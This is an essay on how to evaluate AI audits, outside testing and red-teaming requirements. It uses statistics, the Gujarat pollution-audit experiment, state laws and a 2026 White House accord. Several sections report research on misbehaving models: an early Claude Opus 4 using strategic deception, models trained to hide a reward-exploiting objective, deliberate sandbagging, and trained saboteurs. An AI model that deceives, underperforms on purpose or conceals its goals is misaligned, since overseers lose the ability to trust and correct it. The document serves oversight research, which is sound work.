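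Asking companies what they do would reveal some of the practices they don't publish. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose AI risks, contacted the 178 companies for which it had contact details so that they could correct any errors. Its researchers still think they probably underestimated what companies do. They suggest using interviews to learn about private practices, and incident reports or enforcement actions as independent evidence.

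### Did outside testing change Claude Opus 4?

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to the report Anthropic published with the model, Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo advised against deploying that version inside or outside the company. Anthropic trained the model further, released it in May, and judged that the final version behaved roughly like other deployed models in such situations.

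Apollo's report looks like a case of outside testing that changed a release. To test this, an evaluator would have to ask whether Anthropic would have corrected the behaviour before release even without the report.

The claim that Apollo's report caused the repair has to pass a hoop test, which is that the repair can't have come before the report. The version Apollo tested was too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and Anthropic states that it had not yet fixed the underlying problem in that version. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the repair came after that version. Anthropic might have decided on the repair before Apollo's report arrived, and it has not published the dates that would settle this.

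Other evidence weakens the case that Apollo's findings led to the repair. Anthropic says the findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen. While investigating, the staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only training dataset that dealt with harmful instructions of this kind. Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the assessment, wrote that a colleague pointed out the omission on Slack when the problem started to become clear, and his account doesn't mention Apollo. Fortune (2025) reported that restoring the dataset largely solved the problem, although Anthropic says that the omission was probably not the only cause and that the repair required several kinds of changes to training.

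Anthropic also had no Apollo test results for the final model. A company that fixed a problem because of a test would have good reason to rerun it, although it might not have had time before the launch.

The table puts rough numbers on these clues. They are judgements, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ones.

| Clue | P(clue) if Apollo's report was needed | P(clue) if it was not | Ratio |
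|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had not fixed the version Apollo tested | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic says its staff had largely seen the same behaviour | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A colleague noticed the missing data | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| No results from Apollo's tests for the final model | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 0.15, which lowers a starting probability of 30% to 6%. The second and third clues both come from Anthropic's side and may describe the same events. If they count as one clue, the probability is 11%. With a starting probability of 50%, the result would be 13%, or 23% if the two clues count as one. On the public evidence, Anthropic would probably have corrected the behaviour without Apollo.

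Apollo may still have contributed. Its report could have shown managers that the problem was worse than they thought, or reassured staff that their own tests were not misleading them. Anthropic called the increase in this behaviour over an earlier model highly concerning. An evaluator would need to ask the people who set training priorities whether Apollo's report changed those priorities.

Security flaws in another company's product are a much clearer case. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities while testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer for its user. They could have let a skilled attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported them, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

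Suppose there was a 90% chance of a fix this fast if the report caused it, and a 1 in 200 chance that OpenAI would have fixed these two flaws that day anyway. The ratio is 180, which raises the probability that the report caused the fix that day from 30% to 99%. But OpenAI might have found the flaws itself a month later, so the benefit could be a month less exposure to attack rather than a permanent difference.

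The clues are stronger here because the flaws were specific and the response was immediate. A broad tendency to deceive has many causes, and several teams may work on it for months. Researchers using process tracing will therefore tend to credit outsiders more readily for small patches than for changes in how a company trains its models, even if influence on training matters more.

### Records that would settle the question

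Most of the doubt about Claude Opus 4 comes from missing dates, which a decision log would supply. The log goes further than a release plan written before test results arrive, because the company adds a dated entry whenever the plan changes, listing known flaws, intended repairs and its reasons. To keep the entries private until after the launch, the company could deposit a digital fingerprint of each one (a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the entry) with a regulator.

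Suppose Anthropic had made such an entry the day before it received Apollo's report. If the entry already listed the model's obedience to harmful instructions and a plan to fix it, Apollo's report did not prompt the fix. If the entry showed that the company was preparing to release the model as it was, and in the next entry the company postponed the release and cited Apollo, the evidence would be close to doubly decisive.

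Recording what happens after a report is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the report caused it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document what it did about the findings and why, and submit this to the outside verifier and the body overseeing it. The verifier would then retest the system, including for new faults caused by the repair. These records would show whether the company responded and whether the response worked, but not whether it had already planned the repair. Ordinary security reports often have the same gap. For example, SecurityWeek reports that a flaw in an OpenAI product was disclosed on 4 June and fixed on 8 June, but these dates don't show what OpenAI would have done without the disclosure.

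Forecasts can help fill that gap. Before the company sees a finding, the testers could show it to a small independent panel with access to the company's release plan and list of known flaws. The panel would estimate the probability that the company would fix the flaw before release if nobody reported it. If the panel's forecasts for 40 findings add up to 14 expected fixes and the company then makes 24, the estimated effect of the reports is ten fixes. The forecasts could be biased, so the panel should also make forecasts for flaws that only the company's own staff have found, and compare them with the number of those flaws the company fixes.

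For minor flaws, testers could go further and randomly choose which to report at once and which to report two weeks later. Delaying the report of a serious flaw for an experiment would be indefensible. Comparing how many flaws in each group the company has fixed after two weeks, before the second group is reported, would give a randomised estimate of how reporting affects fixes. One company is enough for this because the flaws are randomised, but the result would apply only to minor flaws at that company.

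Outside researchers need access to these records and freedom to publish what they learn. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on reviewers who work inside a developer, cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. Even so, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Other agreements have an exit clause that lets the developer keep adverse findings from the public. Such a clause may persuade more companies to take part, but it keeps the cases an evaluator most needs out of the published record.

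Access can also disappear for political reasons. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to the UK's AI Security Institute. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, and dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. The interruption may be useful to researchers because the request probably had little to do with how safe any particular model was. They could examine whether developers made fewer late changes to the models the institute didn't test than to those it tested before and after the interruption. With so few models, they would need the decision logs to distinguish the effect of losing the testers from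 ordinary differences between releases.

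## Testing internal and external audit regimes

The Belfer Center researchers studied what companies did after an outside group reported a danger. An audit regime can also fail before that point, if the report is wrong, or succeed before it, if a firm repairs its product before the auditor arrives. An evaluator therefore needs to check separately whether firms fix problems before an audit, whether the audit's findings are accurate, and whether firms act on them.

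| Question | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Are the reports accurate? | The auditor's results | An independent repeat of a random sample of the same tests |
| Does anyone act on them? | Repairs, penalties and delayed releases after a finding | What happened to similar flaws that no auditor reported |
| Does the prospect of an audit change behaviour? | Flaws in a product just before its audit | Flaws in similar products whose makers expect no audit |

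An audit regime can produce accurate reports that managers ignore, or false ones that they act on promptly. The studies of New York's hiring law examined the published audits closely, but nobody repeated the tests to check the numbers.

### Repeating part of an audit

A back-check is an independent repeat of part of an audit. The people who do it should have no stake in the result, and the original auditor should not know which tests they will repeat.

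Suppose an auditor runs 500 tests on a medical chatbot, and a second team repeats 100 of them, picked at random. The two disagree on ten tests. In nine of them the auditor recorded a pass and the second team a failure, and in one the reverse. Some disagreement is expected, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. But if both teams made only random errors of the same kind, the disagreements would split about evenly. A split of nine to one or worse, in either direction, would occur only about 2% of the time, so the auditor is probably too lenient.

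The risk of a back-check can also keep auditors honest. If each result has a 20% chance of a repeat, and an auditor invents k results, the probability that the second team repeats at least one of them is

1 − 0.8ᵏ,

which is 67% for five invented results and 89% for ten.

Both teams have to test the same version of the model, so the developer must preserve a copy. A back-check can't reveal a danger that neither team looked for. To measure how often auditors miss such dangers, an evaluator needs flaws she already knows about, such as ones she planted.

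### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on audit reform comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly emissions audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could, in theory, lose their certification. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

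Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles. A lottery put 233 of these under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
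- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other 240 factories hired their own auditors as before. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare the accuracy of audits under the two systems.

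| Measure | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between the share of readings within the limit in audits and in back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

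Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at factories under the new rules than at factories under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Neither the change in air pollution nor the 2.7 percentage point rise in the share of readings within the legal limits was statistically significant.

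Pollution could fall without much change in compliance because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. These factories were also the most likely to be punished severely if auditors reported their pollution accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

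The experiment therefore shows that the new rules made reports more accurate and factories somewhat cleaner. It doesn't show how much of the drop in pollution came from the regulator acting on reports and how much from factories expecting it to. Before the experiment, the regulator had reviewed audits mostly as a formality because it did not trust them.

The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the results might fade after two years, for instance if auditors began to collude with the people checking them.

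An AI regulator should not expect the same percentages, because a pollution reading is a number with a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, while many AI audits rest on judgement. The Gujarat regulator also used severe penalties, and in the year before the study it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the factories. Where the law attaches no penalty to failing an audit, making auditors more honest might change nothing.

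### Which part of the reform mattered

Every factory under the new rules got the whole package, so the comparison measures only the package's combined effect. The effect of each part matters to anyone who wants to copy the package, because taking away a company's right to choose its auditor will provoke strong opposition, while back-checks mainly cost money. If back-checks produced most of the effect, a regulator could let companies keep choosing their auditors.

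Checks on auditors, higher fees and random assignment probably depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency can still win an auditor business even when someone checks a fifth of the results. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

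The experiment also produced weaker evidence on individual parts of the new rules. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations at factories under the new rules, after adjusting for existing trends. All of those factories' auditors became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could explain the increase. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at comparison factories after a surprise back-check on one of their clients, which suggests that the risk of a check improved reporting by itself.

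A factorial trial could measure the effect of each part separately by assigning each in its own lottery. With two parts, a quarter of firms get both, a quarter get neither, and a quarter get each one alone. Researchers estimate the average effect of one part by comparing the half of firms that got it with the half that didn't. With N firms and an outcome variance of σ², this estimate has variance 4σ²/N. To estimate the interaction, or whether the parts work better together, they have to compare all four groups of N/4 firms, which gives a variance of 16σ²/N. The standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction the same size as the average effect takes four times as many firms. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately.

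### Internal audit and the three lines

A company's own auditors can see more than most outsiders, but they work for the organisation they check. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, addresses this with its Three Lines Model, a 2020 revision of the older "three lines of defence". At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that build, test and release models. The second would be specialists in safety, security and compliance, who advise those teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether everyone else is managing risk properly. They report to the board so that the managers they criticise can't easily silence them. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that frontier developers should adopt this model.

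Research on ordinary companies provides some support for internal audit, but little of it can identify cause and effect. Matthew Ege found in 2015 that companies with more competent and independent internal auditors had less misconduct by managers. Good auditors may deter misconduct, but the correlation could also arise because honest managers are more willing to pay for good auditors.

The outcome measures are ambiguous too. In 2011 Shu Lin and colleagues studied how 214 companies disclosed serious weaknesses in their financial controls. Companies disclosed fewer weaknesses if their internal auditors followed up on old problems, and more if their internal auditors coordinated with the external ones. The researchers interpreted the first result as better prevention and the second as better detection. Both readings are plausible, but if researchers only have a count of disclosed weaknesses,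 they could interpret almost any result as a sign of good auditing.

Comparing units of the same company that have and haven't had an internal audit ensures that differences between companies can't explain the result. Joseph Carcello and colleagues made this comparison in 2020 and found that managers thought risk had fallen more in the audited units. But companies usually audit their riskiest units, where risk might have fallen anyway, and an audit can reassure a manager without reducing the risk.

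An AI developer could get better evidence by randomizing its audit schedule. Suppose it has 90 teams and enough auditors for 60 audits a year. It randomly selects 30 teams to audit with two months' notice, 30 to audit without notice, and 30 to leave unaudited. It excludes teams from the random selection if their work is too dangerous to leave unaudited.

Just before the audits, outside testers check a sample of each team's safety controls. They might check whether anyone reads the alerts from the system that monitors a model for misuse. If 80% of controls work in the teams with notice and 70% in the others, the prospect of an audit raised the share by ten percentage points. The testers return six months later. If the share has risen to 82% in the teams that had a surprise audit but is still 70% in the unaudited teams, the audits led to lasting repairs. If the share has fallen back to 70%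 in the teams with notice, the improvements they made before the audit were temporary.

Controls can work without improving decisions. To test whether internal audit changes decisions, the company should also record in its decision log every finding that a manager disputes. If, for example, managers went ahead with their original plans in all 20 disputes, the auditors probably have little power, even if teams accept hundreds of minor recommendations.

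### What happened when auditors named companies

Outside researchers can sometimes audit a product without the company's permission and publish the result. An early test of whether this works was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. All three made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

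Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* in 2019.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
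| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so a difference-in-differences estimate is impossible. The named companies' average error rate fell by 22.5 percentage points, from 30.0% to 7.5%. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, averaged 26.9% in 2018. If general progress in the field explained the named companies' whole improvement, Amazon and Kairos should have improved by as much, from a starting error rate of about 49%. That is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so general progress probably explains only part of the improvement.

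The named companies may still have differed from the others in some relevant way. IBM said in February 2018 that it had been working on a more accurate version for nine months, so at least part of its improvement was under way before the study came out. The second test also reused the first test's 1,270 portraits of members of parliament. Companies that knew this could have improved on clear, well-lit portraits without improving on blurred images from security cameras.

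Amazon disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had tested its software for analysing faces, not the software for identifying people. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law governing it. The announcements came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one of several causes.

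### How much an audit can promise

Raji and Buolamwini tested products that anyone could buy, but an auditor needs a frontier developer's cooperation to learn how it secures its models or what it does with them before release. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence such an audit justifies.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
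|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly covers a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a wider range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
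| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help readers distinguish a short review of one model from a thorough investigation of a company. But they rank audits by how auditors work, and nobody has measured whether higher-level audits contain fewer errors. Back-checks could test this. If AAL-2 audits are worth their extra cost, a second team should overturn fewer AAL-2 conclusions than AAL-1 conclusions on the same questions.

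The proposal also says that an audit's findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since an update can make a conclusion misleading within days. It calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Experimental evidence supports one such arrangement, Gujarat's central fund, but only as part of a package of changes. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

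Another recommendation is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 to oversee financial auditors. The board's inspectors re-examine a selection of completed audits. In 2023 they found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so this is not an estimate of the failure rate among all audits. An equivalent body for AI should choose at least part of its sample at random.

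### What the law and the White House accord require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire any. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits and also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on the Illinois bill.

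Other measures that states passed in 2026 concern the auditors themselves. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. A register would give evaluators a complete list of auditors to sample from.

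At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
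- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. It had no dates until the White House published a timetable on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

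The internal team's role needs clarifying, because the timetable describes a team that monitors model safety and the accord describes one that checks the monitoring. These are different jobs in the Three Lines Model, and a team that did both would be auditing its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and an assessment firm might even review controls it had helped design. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but readers can easily check her objection against the accord's terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes those terms more bluntly as an instruction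 to "police yourselves".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The signatories have also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord acknowledges that legislation may eventually make sense. This is a fair reply to criticism that the accord is incomplete, provided the companies fill the gaps. Until they do, the announcement that all six have hired an auditor will be evidence only of adoption. Because all six have the same deadline, researchers will also be unable to compare signatories that have an auditor with signatories that don't. Researchers could at least ask the companies to start decision logs before the auditors begin.

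### A trial of auditor assignment and re-audits

A regulator could test the main ideas from Gujarat on a kind of AI with many vendors, such as hiring software. Suppose a state requires yearly audits of 400 vendors and keeps a register of qualified auditors. Two lotteries divide the vendors into four groups of 100.

| | Vendor chooses the auditor | Regulator assigns the auditor by lot |
|---|---|---|
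| No re-audit announced | 100 vendors | 100 vendors |
| Each test has a 20% chance of a repeat, and inaccurate auditors risk suspension | 100 vendors | 100 vendors |

The regulator sets the same fee for every audit, high enough to pay for the work, so differences in pay can't explain the results. Vendors pay the fee directly when they choose the auditor, and through a central fund when the regulator chooses. Each vendor can strike out auditors with a conflict of interest before the draw. An assigned auditor stays for several years, because complicated systems take time to understand.

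At the end of the first year, a second team re-audits 40 randomly chosen systems from each group, repeating ten tests per system. In the groups without an announced check, the re-audits all take place within a few weeks, before auditors can hear of them and become more careful, as some apparently did in Gujarat.

The main measure of accuracy is the share of tests that the auditor passed and the second team failed. Each lottery compares two groups of 80 systems, with 800 tests in each group. If results within a system have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and each group provides as much information as about 286 independent tests. That gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongly passed tests from 29% to 19%.

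Accurate audits justify their cost only if they also lead to better software, so the regulator should record how many confirmed flaws vendors repair within 90 days. Six months after the audits, testers who don't know which group a vendor is in should send new sets of applications through all 400 systems and count how many qualified applicants each one wrongly rejects. To measure the effect of expecting an audit, the regulator could delay the law by a year for another 100 vendors, also chosen by lot, and test their software at the same times.

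There are too few frontier developers for this trial, but a regulator could still choose claims at random for re-audit. Suppose an auditor in Illinois verifies 150 of a developer's safety claims in 2028, and a second team re-checks 30 of them, chosen at random. The second team could work on the company's premises to limit how many people see sensitive information. Even if it confirms all 30, as many as 12 of the 150 conclusions could still be wrong, because a random sample of 30 would miss all 12 errors about 6% of the time. The six signatories of the White House accord could agree to the same check without waiting for a law.

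## Testing red-teaming requirements

Neither a back-check nor the number of flaws a red team found can reveal the flaws it missed. Suppose one team finds 40 of the 200 flaws in a chatbot, and another finds 9 of the 12 in a different chatbot. The first team finds more than four times as many flaws, but it misses 80% of those in its chatbot, while the second misses 25%.

The number of flaws found also rises with effort. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had models attempt simulated cyberattacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A red team that uses AI agents could therefore report more flaws next year only because it used more computing power.

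Some red teams report the share of their attacks that succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows why this share can reveal little about safety. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold (0.9/0.1). If the attack instead works on 85% of safe models, a failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15/0.10).

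### Planting flaws

In a planted-flaw test, an evaluator puts known faults into a copy of the system that the developer will never release, and counts how many the red team finds. If the team finds 14 of 20, its estimated detection rate is 70%. With p = 0.7, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

or about 48% to 85%. The team might miss half of such flaws or only one in seven. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would take roughly 320 planted flaws.

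The rate applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Flaws that users found in earlier products are good ones to copy, since a red team has already missed them.

The share of planted flaws that testers find also depends on how many were planted. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code with planted security flaws. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one and 62% when each had three. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% with one flaw per file and 39% with nine. Both models are now old, but any team that stops looking after a few successes would show the same pattern. An evaluator should therefore plant about as many flaws as a real product is likely to have.

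### Searching models for hidden objectives

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model exploited systematic errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train chatbots, and concealed that it was doing so. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

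With only one team of that kind, nobody can tell whether limited access, less skill or bad luck was to blame. The simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* suggest that the value of access depends on the task. Seeing a model's internal calculations was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answers for others. More queries and computing power helped more than this access did in measuring how differently a model treats two groups.

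Unlike people, AI agents can repeat such a search without remembering the answer from earlier attempts. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled many agents' findings found it in 42%. The researchers had used the model with this objective to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on other models.

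Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models. In each attempt, an agent had ten guesses to identify a model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Its success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model, averaging 51.3% across all tools for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer agents may well do better.

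*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test that included clean models. A team had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests of their abilities; two were. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three clean models, and the only model it recommended deploying was one of the two underperformers. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it had classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The people who built the models were trying to fool the team, so flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find.

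Anthropic did better at catching models that did not try to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and gave them, along with two other models, to a researcher and an AI agent to audit. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, and the researcher found the other two by reading the conversations that the agent had rated most suspicious.

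| Experiment | Who searched | Flawed models caught | Clean models wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hidden objective | Four human teams | One model, by 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| The same model | AI agents | In 13% of attempts, or 42% with pooling | None included |
| AuditBench | AI agent | In 35.5% of attempts, or 58.0% with the best tool | None included |
| Underperforming models, before training access | One human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
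| Underperforming models, with training access | The same team | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Overt saboteurs | One researcher with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

These counts are too small to give a reliable detection rate for human teams, but they suggest that finding an obvious flaw is poor evidence that a team can find a concealed one.

A test of a red team must include clean models, because otherwise a team that reports a flaw in every model would get a perfect score. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined an unmodified Llama model for hidden quirks. In 8% to 53% of attempts, depending on the instructions the model had received, the auditor correctly concluded that there were none. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and a red team catches 70% of those but also reports flaws in half of the clean models. Among 100 models,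 it would make 7 correct reports and 45 false ones, so only 13% of its reports would be correct.

An evaluator should also confirm that each planted flaw works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench, and only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour. If a team found five of the seven working flaws, counting all 13 would put its detection rate at 38% instead of 71%.

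### Estimating what two teams missed

Two independent teams can estimate how many flaws they both missed without anyone planting flaws first. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use it to decide when to stop inspecting a program. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that the more the inspectors' findings overlap, the fewer undiscovered defects probably remain.

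Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and another finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 24 imply a total of 60. With n₁ and n₂ for the two teams' counts and m for the overlap,

N = n₁n₂/m = (30 × 24)/12 = 60.

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws out of an estimated 60, so about 18 remain undiscovered. Because the counts are small, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 49 to 84.

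The formula assumes that a flaw which one team finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) likewise treats the inspectors' detections as independent. Easy flaws break this assumption, because both teams tend to find them. The same counts could arise from 80 flaws:

| Type of flaw | Actual number | Found by team A | Found by team B | Found by both |
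|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Hard | 60 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| All | 80 | 30 | 24 | 12 |

Here team A finds 75% of the easy flaws and 25% of the hard ones, and team B finds 60% and 20%. The formula still gives a total of 60, but the teams have missed 38 flaws instead of 18, and 36 of those are hard.

Time pressure probably makes this worse. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of capture-recapture that allow for differences between flaws and between testers. These versions use results from several rounds of testing, so a regulator would need more than two small teams to use them well.

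The estimate can also be too high. If one team focuses on cyberattacks and the other on self-harm, they will have few findings in common even if together they have found nearly every flaw. So both teams should have the same scope, and they shouldn't share findings until they finish. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, because treating two wordings of one attack as separate flaws reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate.

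For ordinary use, the number of remaining flaws may matter less than the chance that someone will run into one. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If eight kinds of failure each occurred once in 2,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session will produce a new kind is about 8/2,000, or 0.4%.

A developer who keeps checking this figure and stops testing at a convenient moment may stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The bound holds only if the test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in ways the developer can correct for. It is therefore little help against a determined attacker, who will look for failures that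 ordinary users almost never encounter.

### Harm after release

Finding a flaw prevents harm only if the developer fixes it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) that red-teaming attempts to measure security but does not improve it. An evaluator should therefore also compare harm or misuse after release between systems that were tested more and systems that were tested less.

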